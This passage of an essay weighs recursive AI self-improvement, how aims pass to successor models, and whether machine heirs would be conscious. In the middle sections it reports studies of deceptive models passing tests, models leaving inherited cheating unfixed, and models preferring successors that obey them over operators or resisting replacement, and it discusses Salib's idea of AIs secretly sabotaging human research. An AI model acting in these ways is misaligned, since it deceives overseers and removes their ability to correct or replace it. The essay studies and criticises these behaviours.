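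In the basic version of this model, adding staff or chips does not change R, because it speeds up new gains and the depletion of easy ideas by the same factor. A company can therefore move very fast with R below 1. It can also raise R above 1 without building a better AI model. If a is 3, h is 2 and half of the benefit gets through, R is 0.75. If the company clears its review queue so that 80% gets through, R rises to 1.2.

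Crossing the threshold may not look dramatic, because each improvement has to pass through a whole development cycle before it helps produce the next one. Burtsev shows that an advantage can multiply by at most R per cycle, however much research a company does. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the advantage grows by at most 44% a year.

In his simulations, human-level AI arrives after 24 years without feedback, and superintelligence 72 years later. With the strongest feedback he tried, human-level AI takes four and a half years and superintelligence less than six months more. These are not forecasts, because the 24 years come from expert surveys with medians around 2050, and nobody has measured the strengths of feedback he compares. The simulations are still useful for showing that feedback shortens the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence far more than it shortens the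 wait for human-level AI.

The threshold may also apply to the industry as a whole. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, but each also gains 0.4 from the other's advances, through published papers or staff who change jobs. Their combined R is 1.1, so improvements grow as they pass back and forth. METR's study of a single company could miss this.

A real acceleration can also end soon. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up only until those are bare. Some parts of AI training have similarly limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Once AI has done the easily checked work, the speed of research depends on the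 parts that remain.

### Measurements that would tell the cases apart

The most direct evidence would be how much each further step in a model's ability raises research productivity. A company could give a new model to a random half of its researchers a month before the rest and compare what the two groups achieve. If the gain per point on an index of model ability rises from one model to the next, the feedback loop is getting stronger. If staff report ever larger gains while the company's overall pace of research stays at twice its old level, harder ideas or scarce compute are offsetting the extra gains.

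Estimating the return to research requires data that companies used to publish and mostly no longer do, especially how much compute they use to train each model. It also requires knowing how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for spending on running AI researchers. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have been 1% or less at the start, but we can't tell from the statement whether it is now 5% or 50%.

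Outsiders can follow some public records. METR's *Notes* describe two studies that use them. One separates human from AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The other looks for faster discovery in mathematics, algorithms and computer security. If AI contributions kept coming steadily after the easy ones had been made, that would count against the apple-picking explanation.

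To measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling is probably too small a change to be informative. With equal weights and fixed compute, twice the labour gives 1.46 times the effort if σ is 2, 1.41 times if it is 1 and 1.33 times if it is 1/2, and no manager can guess that precisely. Ten times the labour gives 4.3, 3.2 or 1.8 times the effort for the same values of σ, and an experiment could detect those differences. A company can now run that experiment without hiring anyone, by giving one team ten times as many AI agents as another, as long as the chips that run the agents are not taken from the team's compute for experiments.

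## Would successors keep their makers' aims?

A laboratory that gives more of its research to AI agents also gives them more influence over the next model. Almost everyone in the debate over self-improving machines has a stake in whether that model will keep its makers' aims. Moravec trusted machine heirs because he expected them to share our goals and values. People who want self-building machines as tools need the tenth generation to do the job they gave the first. Many others would rather wait, mainly because there is no reliable way to pass on aims.

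Small risks add up over a long line of successors. If each generation has a 99% chance of keeping its predecessor's aims, and nobody repairs the failures, the original aims have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations. Perfect copying would also be a problem, because it would preserve any mistake in the original aims. People therefore need successors that keep good aims but still let someone correct bad ones.

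### A machine that changes itself only with proof

The Gödel machine is the ideal case, because it rewrites itself only after proving that the change serves its present goal. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives it a program for solving problems, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, the designers' assumptions about the environment, and the goal. The goal is typically to maximise the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life,

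u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

where r(t) is the reward at time t and T is the end of the machine's life. The machine then works as follows.

1. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof about it. It builds the proof from the axioms by fixed rules, so no invalid step can get in.
2. The proof must establish that switching to the new program at a stated time gives a higher u than leaving the software as it is.
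3. The machine checks that the stated time has not passed.
4. It runs the new program, which may replace any of the old software, including the proof searcher.

Keeping the current software would still allow it to search for better rewrites later. A proof that switching now is better than keeping it therefore also shows that switching now is better than waiting, provided the axioms are consistent.

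The machine evaluates every change by its present goal. If the goal is to maximise a factory's output, the machine will not adopt the goal of saving electricity unless it can prove that doing so would raise output. The same test would also protect a badly written goal.

Some of these proofs could be easy. Making the proof searcher twice as fast is almost certainly worth the moment it takes, whatever the exact value of u. But the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove worthwhile, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much in such cases either. This reply is hard to accept, since engineers constantly improve things by trying a change and seeing what happens.

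Nobody can produce a proof of this kind for a language model. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training, and it interacts with people, whose behaviour no set of axioms describes. Aims such as honesty also have no formal definition, so the theorem to be proved cannot be stated. Zhang and colleagues report that practical self-improving systems, including agents that rewrite their own code, rely on statistical tests instead.

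Tests can select for the wrong values. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), simulated populations of models inherit values, and test results determine which models survive. Most testing strategies produced deceptive models that scored highly but had poor values. Only a combination of improving evaluators and tests that adapted to the models significantly improved all three of the study's measures. The result depends on the simulation's rules, but it illustrates how a long line of successors could get better at passing tests while losing the aims the tests were meant to check.

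### Why a proof system cannot vouch for itself

Even an agent that reasons entirely by proof has trouble approving a successor. A smarter successor is useful because it will find answers its maker can't. An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls the Vingean principle. The agent therefore has to approve the successor for more general reasons, such as the fact that the successor acts only on proofs.

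Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found in 2013 that the obvious way to preserve a machine's aims in its successors does not work. The announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose a robot runs a greenhouse and may open a valve only after proving that this is safe for the plants. To decide whether to build a faster robot with the same rule and axioms, it needs an argument like this one.

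1. The new robot will open a valve only if it has a proof that doing so is safe.
2. If there is such a proof, opening the valve is safe.
3. So the new robot will open only valves that are safe to open.

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks the second step. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can prove "if this system proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. The first robot can therefore take the second step only for valves that it could prove safe without help, although the new robot was meant for the other valves as well. Adding the second step as a general axiom about the enlarged system would be worse, because the system could then prove anything, including that flooding the greenhouse is safe.

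A stronger proof system can verify a weaker one, so the first robot could approve a successor with slightly weaker axioms. But that successor could only approve a machine with still weaker axioms, so each generation of supposedly improving machines could prove less than the one before.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) shows why it does not help to add a rule letting the robot act when it has proved that a safety proof exists, even if it does not have that proof. The robot might prove that either the valve is safe or a proof of its safety exists, without proving either half. That should be enough to act on, but the new rule does not cover it, and Löb's theorem rules out extending the rule to every such case.

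Later work has found ways around the obstacle, though they have drawbacks. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two alternatives that avoid this inconsistency.

Agents that reason with probabilities are less constrained, because they can treat "there is probably a good argument for this" as evidence and change their minds if it turns out to be wrong. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results for agents of this kind that choose whatever they expect to have the best outcome. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self.

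Their first result concerns an agent that chooses all its future responses at once, in a world where outcomes depend only on its outward behaviour. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself. But this agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later one.

The second result covers an agent that decides one step at a time. It also assumes that the agent never fails to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, loses its memory, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and it would have done better to modify itself beforehand to press green. Demski and colleagues call the faith that such failures will not arise "bold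 and unjustifiable", and they say such theorems are far from giving much practical advice.

Löb's theorem therefore rules out one way for an agent to be certain that its successor will behave well, but the agent could still have good evidence that it will. In its report, MIRI considered it unlikely that real agents would rely entirely on proofs. With learned systems, the more pressing problem is to find out what a model's aims are and whether training has changed them.

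### What one model passes to another

An exact copy of a model has the same aims as the original because the two files are identical. Improving the model requires changing it, which can alter its aims. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) shows a simple version of this trade-off. When models reproduced by copying their parameters with random changes, the changes broke the copying process. Some populations collapsed, while others switched mutation off and stopped evolving.

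Companies often train new models on text that older models wrote, which can pass on the older models' traits in surprising ways. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat, with variations, a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues.

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
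3. They train a "student" model on the rest, without showing it the instruction about cats. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal. Nief and colleagues used 50 different questions and collected 100 answers to each.

The student sometimes answers with cats, and may even make a pun on "purr". Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for a few animals in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

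Nief and colleagues found that the effect is real but fragile. In open models it depends on LoRA, a method that saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect also varies greatly with the size of the add-on, called its rank. Qwen normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so in 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all of the student's parameters, the effect disappeared.

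The effect also depended on the opening instruction that tells the model what it is. Students trained under an instruction calling them ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers when the same instruction appeared in the test. With Qwen's usual instruction, the figure was 0.9%.

These findings make accidental transfer through meaningless data look less likely when a company trains a whole model. The question remains open for OpenAI's models, because the company does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service. The dependence on context also makes the trait harder to test for, since a student model could pass a test under one instruction and show the trait under another.

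A new model can also pick up values from its reward model, the AI model that scores its answers during training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built from Meta's Llama lean towards agency (values such as achievement), while those built from Google's Gemma lean towards communion (values such as closeness to others). The study traced the difference to the Llama and Gemma models themselves. A developer who replaces the training data but keeps the reward model may therefore still pass on an older model's leanings.

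A successor may also inherit unfinished work. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested leading models on tasks in which a weaker model had already misbehaved, for example by cheating on a coding test. The new model had to check the work, repair it and tell its team. The models passed 81% of these tasks, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In many cases, the model pointed out the cheating but didn't fix it.

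*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Six models revised their own instructions in 54 experiments. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, and in some runs they lasted through more than 100 changes. No model developed values that favoured deception or harm, even with complete freedom. But the models rewrote only a description of how they should behave, and their parameters stayed the same. The stability may come mostly from those parameters, which a real successor might not share.

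### What models choose for their successors

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked models to decide whom their successors should serve, which none of the experiments above did. They first trained several versions of each of five open models, each version with a different meaning for "I": its file of parameters, its model family, its goal, its preferences or the single process now running. Each version was trained on 1,200 short dialogues that contained no preferences, intentions or value judgments.

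The researchers then told each model that it had developed a far more capable successor and would retire, with a backup kept. The model had to choose whether to train the successor as its own continuation, as an independent system that put the old model's instructions above the operator's, or as an independent system that followed the operator.

| What "I" means to the model | Continuation of the old model | Obeys the old model first | Follows the operator |
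|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its parameters | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| The running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

A successor has new parameters and runs as a new process, but it can belong to its maker's family or share its maker's goal or preferences. Models that identified with something a successor could share were much less likely to hand the successor to the operator.

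Hao and Ho also told the models without special training that they were the last holders of their preferences and asked them how to configure a successor. In 98% of answers, the models chose a successor that kept those preferences. This does not contradict the table, because a successor can keep its predecessor's preferences and still follow the operator. But it means people would need to get the preferences right before the line of successors starts, or keep the power to change them.

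All of this evidence concerns stated choices. The models picked from fixed options, had no tools and built nothing, and each version came from a single training run. The study is still a useful warning. Hao and Ho got large changes from plain descriptions of what a model is, with no instruction to seek power or survive, and companies already publish documents that describe their models in this way.

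### Whether an AI would refuse to build a successor

Hao and Ho's models could not decline to build a successor. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a capable AI would often want to decline. Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" only to describe how such a system would act.

He applies the usual case for fearing AI to AI itself. A more capable system with different aims would threaten its maker, whether the maker is a person or a machine. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, but it comes to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting. The developers see the successor as an improvement because it makes more paper clips, but it is a disaster for the first AI because it will use the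 world's metal for casting instead of bending it.

Something similar has happened on a small scale. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarcer than chests. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

Making exact copies may not help either. If an AI's goal is to maximise the metal that it bends itself, a copy will aim to bend the most metal itself, so it will be a competitor.

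Salib then considers the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own aims. In three of the six possible orders, it can align a successor before it recognises the danger, so it never pauses. In the other three, it stops at some point and waits until it has solved alignment. Salib expects one of these last three, because most people can understand the danger but nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human ability, "at least if the AIs have their way".

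As of late 2026 there is no sign of this, and Anthropic's models are helping the company develop their successors faster. This is weak evidence against Salib's argument, which concerns systems that have their own aims and can act on them. Current models may not be such systems, and their developers make the decisions.

Some of Hao and Ho's results support his premise. They asked models whether a maintainer should shut a model down and give its work to an unrelated system. Models without special training agreed 58% of the time. Those that identified with their preferences agreed only 13% of the time, but 84% of the time if the replacement was identical. When asked, a model that identifies with its preferences seems to object to a successor that lacks them.

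The weaker part of the argument is the step from danger to refusal. Suppose an AI has a chance q of achieving its aims as it is. A successor would keep those aims with probability k and, if it did, achieve them with probability s. If a successor with other aims is worth nothing to the AI, building one makes sense when

k × s > q.

If s is 90%, an AI that already has an 80% chance of success should build a successor only if k is above 89%. If its own chance is 10%, it should build one whenever k is above 11%. An AI that its company will replace next year is probably closer to the second case, because refusing to build a successor would not preserve its aims. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, similarly argues that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, since greater ability helps with almost any goal.

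Some improvements also carry little risk. An AI could write more efficient software to run its existing parameters, making it faster without retraining. Salib objects that to get faster hardware, the AI might need to build a chip factory, which people would notice. That objection does not apply to better software, which can be written without a new factory.

Refusal might not be safe for people either. Salib suggests that AI systems might cooperate to stop human researchers from building better ones, by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code. He presents this as a way AI might save humanity from superintelligence. But developers could not rely on AI systems for help with safety research if those systems secretly sabotaged their work.

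### Letting AI do the alignment research

If people can't keep up with self-improving machines, perhaps AI can work out how to pass on the right aims. Many people in and around the leading laboratories who care about safety want to automate alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend.

Conitzer objects that creating the automated researcher would be the last alignment work people did. Letting it consult simulated people would not help much, because an imperfect simulation would rest on a learned model of people. Developers would already have tried to build such a model into the AI, so the simulation would add no independent check. Conitzer thinks some automated alignment work is better than none if self-improvement is going to start anyway, but he compares relying on it to a "Hail Mary", a desperate long pass in American football.

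The best reply is that nobody has to hand over everything at once. People could let AI do more of the work with each generation and keep examining the results. The first automated researcher would not need to be perfect if each generation found and repaired enough of the faults it inherited. Suppose a line of systems has E faults, each generation repairs a share c of them, and training adds d new ones. The next generation then has

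(1 − c)E + d

faults, and over time the number settles at d/c. If each generation repairs half of the faults, the total settles at twice the number that each round of training adds. If it repairs only 5%, the total settles at twenty times that number, and if it repairs none, the total grows without limit.

There is some evidence that AI can do this kind of work. Anthropic's agents beat two human researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, which would be necessary at every step in a line of successors, though the result did not transfer cleanly to large models. In a separate Anthropic test, an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the Claude website. That is impressive, because the company's engineers had missed these bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them.

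Faulty aims may be harder to repair than faulty code. The takeover tests showed that a model can notice inherited cheating and leave it in place, so finding a fault does not ensure that it gets fixed. A model with bad aims might also hide them from its reviewers, which would lower c when it most needed to be high.

The reply to Conitzer therefore works only while self-improvement is slow enough for people to stop between generations and check that repairs are keeping up. A laboratory could at least estimate c now, by planting faults in a model and counting how many its AI researchers find and fix. The estimate would probably be too high, because people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. Conitzer cites models reasoning their way out of their own safety training as one failure that surprised researchers.

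## Would anything of value be lost if machines replaced people?

Suppose engineers learned to pass on aims reliably, and machines that shared their makers' aims took over everything people now do. Whether this would be a loss depends first on whether the machines would be conscious, that is, whether they would have experiences such as pain or the taste of coffee. If they had none, machine heirs could not have good lives, and nobody could survive by moving into a machine. Even if they were conscious, people who hoped to move into one would want to know whether they or a copy would wake up there. Even someone satisfied on both points might regret the end of the human species.

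### Whether a computer could understand

In *Mind Children*, Moravec took it for granted that a computer with the right program would have a mind. The physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in February 1990, complained that Moravec never mentioned that this was controversial. Penrose distinguished three views on the question.

| View | Could a computer simulate all that a brain does? | Would the simulation be conscious? | What follows for people |
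|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec and "strong AI" | Yes | Yes | Conscious machines overtake them |
| The philosopher John Searle | Yes | No | Machines that feel nothing could rule them |
| Penrose | No | No | They keep supplying the understanding |

Penrose based his own view on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any system F of mechanical rules that can do basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G(F) that in effect states "F cannot prove this sentence". F cannot prove it, so it is true. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that it is true and must therefore be doing something that no set of rules can do.

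But G(F) is true only if F is consistent, so the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, And Mathematics*, a review of Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind*, points out that the rules behind human reasoning might be as complicated as the brain itself. Nobody could inspect such a system and see that it never leads to a contradiction. Chalmers adds that a program simulating a brain need not consist of axioms and rules that each look obviously right, as Penrose expected, since it might just run and eventually output "yes" or "no".

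*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a less famous argument that does not require anyone to inspect F. A simplified version follows.

1. A mathematician supposes that F captures all her mathematical reasoning.
2. She knows her reasoning is sound, so F must be sound. So must F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F".
3. It follows that G(F′) is true and that F′ cannot prove it.
4. But she has just established G(F′) using only F and the supposition that she is F, which together make up F′.
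5. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture her reasoning, whatever F is.

Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this argument at first, but later rejected its second step, in which she knows that she is sound. The sentence "I do not believe this sentence" shows the problem. If she believed it, she would have contradictory beliefs. She is certain that she has none, so she concludes that she does not believe it. But that is what the sentence states, so she now believes it. Any reasoner who is completely certain of her own consistency reaches the same contradiction, whether or not she follows rules as a computer does. Chalmers adapted the point from Löb's theorem, which also prevents a robot that relies on proofs from proving that its successor can be trusted.

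Penrose (1996) answered in the journal *PSYCHE* that the trouble disappears if the reasoner judges only statements that a particular computation never stops. These include G(F′) but not the paradoxical sentence. He described a system that asserts every true statement of this kind and no false ones, and can consistently trust itself. This shows that self-trust need not be contradictory, but such a system could never make a mistake, and human mathematicians do. If they trust their reasoning only because it has usually worked, they lack the certainty that the second step requires, and a computer could trust itself on the same grounds.

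Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, replied with an imaginary conversation in which a robot presents Penrose with the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." If Penrose believed it, he would be mistaken, so the sentence is true, and everyone except Penrose can believe it without error. The fictional Penrose objects that this is only the old liar paradox in sloppy English. The comparison is loose, but the point is fair. A second robot can assert the Gödel sentence that the first cannot, so the first robot's limit does not show that people are superior to machines in general.

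AI models have since solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Their success does not refute the Gödel argument, which concerns the limits of what an ideal mathematician could prove, but it does undermine Penrose's reassuring view that people would go on guiding society because computers would never achieve real insight. Someone who still doubts that machines can be conscious is now closer to Searle's position, and Penrose thought that if Searle was right, the future of consciousness on Earth could be "a dismal one".

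### Simulating a mind and having one

Searle's argument is about whether running a program is enough for understanding, and it sets no limit on what computers can do. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the book tells him which symbols to pass back. His answers convince them that they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer following the same rules has nothing the man lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. He thought a simulated brain need not have a mind, just as a simulated rainstorm does not get anyone wet.

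Critics usually reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese, just as a brain can even though none of its neurons do. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, and so become the whole system, but still not understand Chinese. His critics say that the man's head would then contain a second mind that did understand it.

The rainstorm example is also one-sided. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated calculator does add, so it matters whether consciousness is more like wetness or addition. Searle thought it was like wetness, a product of what neurons physically do, and he accepted that a machine with the same physical powers could be conscious. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that heirs running on ordinary computers would be conscious, but it doesn't rule out consciousness in other kinds of artificial heir.

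In the 1990s Chalmers argued for the other side with a thought experiment that resembles Moravec's surgery. Suppose surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals, so the patient's behaviour cannot change. If the final machine is not conscious, then either consciousness disappeared when a single neuron was replaced, which is hard to believe, or it faded gradually. If it faded, then halfway through, a rational patient had only faint experiences but sincerely insisted that colours looked as bright as ever. Chalmers thought it very unlikely that anyone could be so wrong about their own experience, so he concluded that the machine would be conscious.

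Penrose had drawn the opposite conclusion in his 1990 review. He wrote that a patient might not notice the loss of a small part of the cortex, and that less and less of the conscious self would remain to notice further losses, until awareness was gone. Some patients blinded by brain damage do deny that they are blind, but they are usually confused in other ways too, whereas Chalmers's imagined patient reasons perfectly.

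Even if Chalmers is right, his argument applies only to machines that reproduce a brain's workings in detail. A language model is not a copy of anyone's neurons, and no series of small replacements would turn a person into one. The argument therefore supports mind transfer much better than it supports replacing people with machines of other designs.

### Looking for consciousness in AI systems

Asking an AI model whether it is conscious is not much use. It has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people describe their experiences, and its developers may have trained it to answer such questions in a particular way.

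Butlin, Long and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2023 and developed it in a 2025 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They take the leading scientific theories of consciousness, list what each requires a conscious system to do, and check whether an AI system does it. For example, global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a small central store broadcasts it to many specialised processes. The 2023 report listed 14 of these requirements, which it called indicators. It found that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators.

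This method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, so someone who agrees with Searle would not be persuaded by its results. The theories are also unsettled. In 2025 a large collaboration reported in *Nature* that tests of two leading theories on 256 people contradicted important predictions of both.

Experiments can at least test whether a model's reports about itself depend on what is happening inside it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted the pattern of activity for a concept inside Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time. Some theories hold that consciousness requires a system to monitor its own states. The experiment is evidence of a limited ability to do this, but it is not evidence that the models feel anything.

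In January 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published a statistical model that combines many theories and indicators of consciousness. Shiller, who defends artificial replacement, led the work. Under this model, the evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively. Theories that require a living body counted strongly against it, while those that stress complex thinking were much more favourable.

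The uncertainty matters because competition could produce unconscious successors without anyone wanting them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a civilisation of extraordinary wealth and technology in which no one is conscious, and called it a Disneyland with no children. *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarises how this could happen. If artificial minds can earn wages more effectively without conscious experience, minds that lack it could displace those that have it. Minds might also outsource so much of their thinking that they barely remained separate individuals.

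The reading group also quotes Robin Hanson, who thinks people are too quick to condemn a future of emulated minds. Hanson compares them to parents who disown their children for betraying the family's values. Such parents may have a point, but they should first look carefully at their children. This is good advice if emulations are conscious, but it doesn't address Bostrom's worry that they might not be.

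Dan Faggella's argument also depends on consciousness. At a symposium on "worthy successors" that Vox attended in New York in September 2025, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether a better torch should take over. On this argument, replacing people with machines wrongly believed to be conscious would end the consciousness that the handover was supposed to spread.

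### Whether a copy would be the same person

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) contrasts two accounts of whether a conscious emulation of a brain would be the same person as the original. On the "body identity" account, a person is a particular living body, so a copy is someone else. On the "pattern identity" account, which Moravec accepted, a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and everything else is "mere jelly". The person would therefore survive if that process continued in a computer.

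Layer-by-layer surgery leaves only one patient at a time, which makes pattern identity easier to accept. But Moravec also imagined scanning the whole brain at once without damaging it. Suppose a clinic scans a woman and starts the copy while she is still in the chair. If the clinic then painlessly kills her, body identity implies that the patient has died, even though the copy survives. Moravec thought nothing would be lost if either version were destroyed at the moment of copying, because the other could still do or think everything she might have. But he thought destroying either after both had lived for a year would be murder, because each would by then be a unique person, and that the loss would grow steadily in between. He concluded that a recent backup should comfort someone in danger.

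Pattern identity has a logical problem. If the woman in the chair and the copy are both the person who walked in, they must be the same person, yet by evening only one of them may have a headache. Moravec answered that a person is like a message, which remains one message however many copies are printed, but that active copies gradually become different people. By that definition, someone who has never been copied also becomes a different person over the years. Moravec admitted that there was no obvious point at which this happens.

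Moravec also extended the idea beyond his own definition. A computer worn like a pair of glasses might watch its owner for decades, learn to predict every move, and take over the owner's life when the owner died. It could reproduce its owner's behavior without reproducing the process inside the owner. Penrose complained that Moravec would even resurrect long-dead people from surviving information about them, which Penrose considered physically impossible.

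In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker argues that uploading preserves identity, while accepting that if someone can be uploaded once, billions of copies could exist. A critic in The New Atlantis objects that such arguments tacitly rely on a soul, because something has to travel from the old body to the new one. This objection would not have troubled Moravec much. He chose the word "dualism" for his title and thought that a mind could be independent of its machinery without being supernatural, much as a story can outlive any particular book. The critic also complains that copying forces its defenders to make up arbitrary rules. That is harder to answer, since Moravec had trouble drawing the line.

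In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit offered a way around the problem by suggesting that identity may not be what matters. Suppose surgeons could transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and that he would survive if only one half were transplanted. If both transplants succeed, two people wake up. They cannot both be him, because they are two different people. But it would be odd to say that he has died, since he would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, the chain of memories, intentions and character that links someone to a later person, and that one person can be linked in this way to two later people.

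Parfit applied this to a man on Earth whose replica is alive on Mars. The scanner has damaged the man's heart, and he will die within days. Parfit thought that dying while the replica lived on was about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica would continue the man's mental life. This implies that ordinary survival is less special than people suppose. The view also fits with continuity coming in degrees. As a transferred mind replaced most of its memories with other people's, it would keep less and less of what matters.

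Many people find this hard to believe about themselves. The woman in the chair wants to know whether she will ever feel anything again, and that seems to have a yes-or-no answer. Moravec assumed that pattern identity is true when he dismissed such fears as an instinct left over from a time when nobody had copies. Questioning the copy would not help, because it would remember walking into the clinic and claim to be her whichever account was right. Two people could agree on every physical fact about the scan and still disagree about whether to have one, because they care about different kinds of continuity.

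In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles rejected Moravec's view that a mind is information that can move from one medium to another without changing. She argued that information always has some physical form, and that human thought depends on a human body. Moravec could reply that his definition of the pattern includes the body, and the roadmap for brain emulation calls for a simulated one. But he also promised patients a new body of any style and material, and the power to postpone boredom. If Hayles is right, those changes would alter the person he was trying to preserve. How much is partly a factual question, which researchers could begin to study by giving an emulated animal an unfamiliar body.

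### If the successors were conscious and happy

Humanity could die out without violence and leave conscious successors whose lives go very well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes the end of the human species from the destruction of humanity's future, because successors might continue what people started. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has to say what would count as continuing what people started.

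*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) divides views about human extinction into three groups. On "equivalence" views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, for instance because people suffer or die early. On "further-loss" views, something more is lost, such as future generations or unfinished projects. "Pro-extinctionists" think it would be better if humanity no longer existed. If machines replaced people without causing suffering or early deaths, people who hold equivalence views would have no reason to object, but those who hold further-loss views would have to decide whether the machines could make up for the loss.

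**Counting everyone's welfare equally.** Shiller's case for replacement assumes that a good life counts just as much whoever lives it. *Eigenism* (2026) warns that if digital minds need few resources, what supports one person might instead support a great many machines whose lives are barely worth living. Adding up welfare would then favour the machines. Parfit called a similar result the "Repugnant Conclusion". Shiller can avoid it because he argues for creatures with better lives, not just more of them, but he still has to accept that those better lives need not be human.

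*Eigenism* proposes to give individuals more weight in a community when they contribute something irreplaceable. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each member of a group with what they add, averaged over every order in which members could join. If any one of n identical AI agents could do a job worth 100, each gets credit for 100/n, which is almost nothing when there are a billion of them. A person who alone could supply something worth 100 gets credit for all of it. This is a reason not to make huge numbers of copies, but it is risky protection for people, because they would become replaceable too if machines could do whatever they contribute.

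**Preferring one's own kind.** In *why i am not a successionist*, Panickssery (2025) objects to machines replacing people because she prefers humanity as she prefers her own family. She would not have her relatives sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She does not claim that only biological humans have value, and agrees that this would be hard to justify. She can accept great change if each generation comes from the last and approves of the next, as when apes gradually became human. But she compares replacement by machines to a case in which apes raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the apes and take over.

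Some commenters on her essay replied that a preference does not deserve respect just because biology put it there. One said that he also had a hardwired urge to hurt people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. Another answered that such an urge interferes with other things people want, while love of one's own kind usually doesn't. But that love could interfere too, if it left no room for other beings who could be happy. Google's co-founder Larry Page made the complaint more harshly in 2015, accusing Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over.

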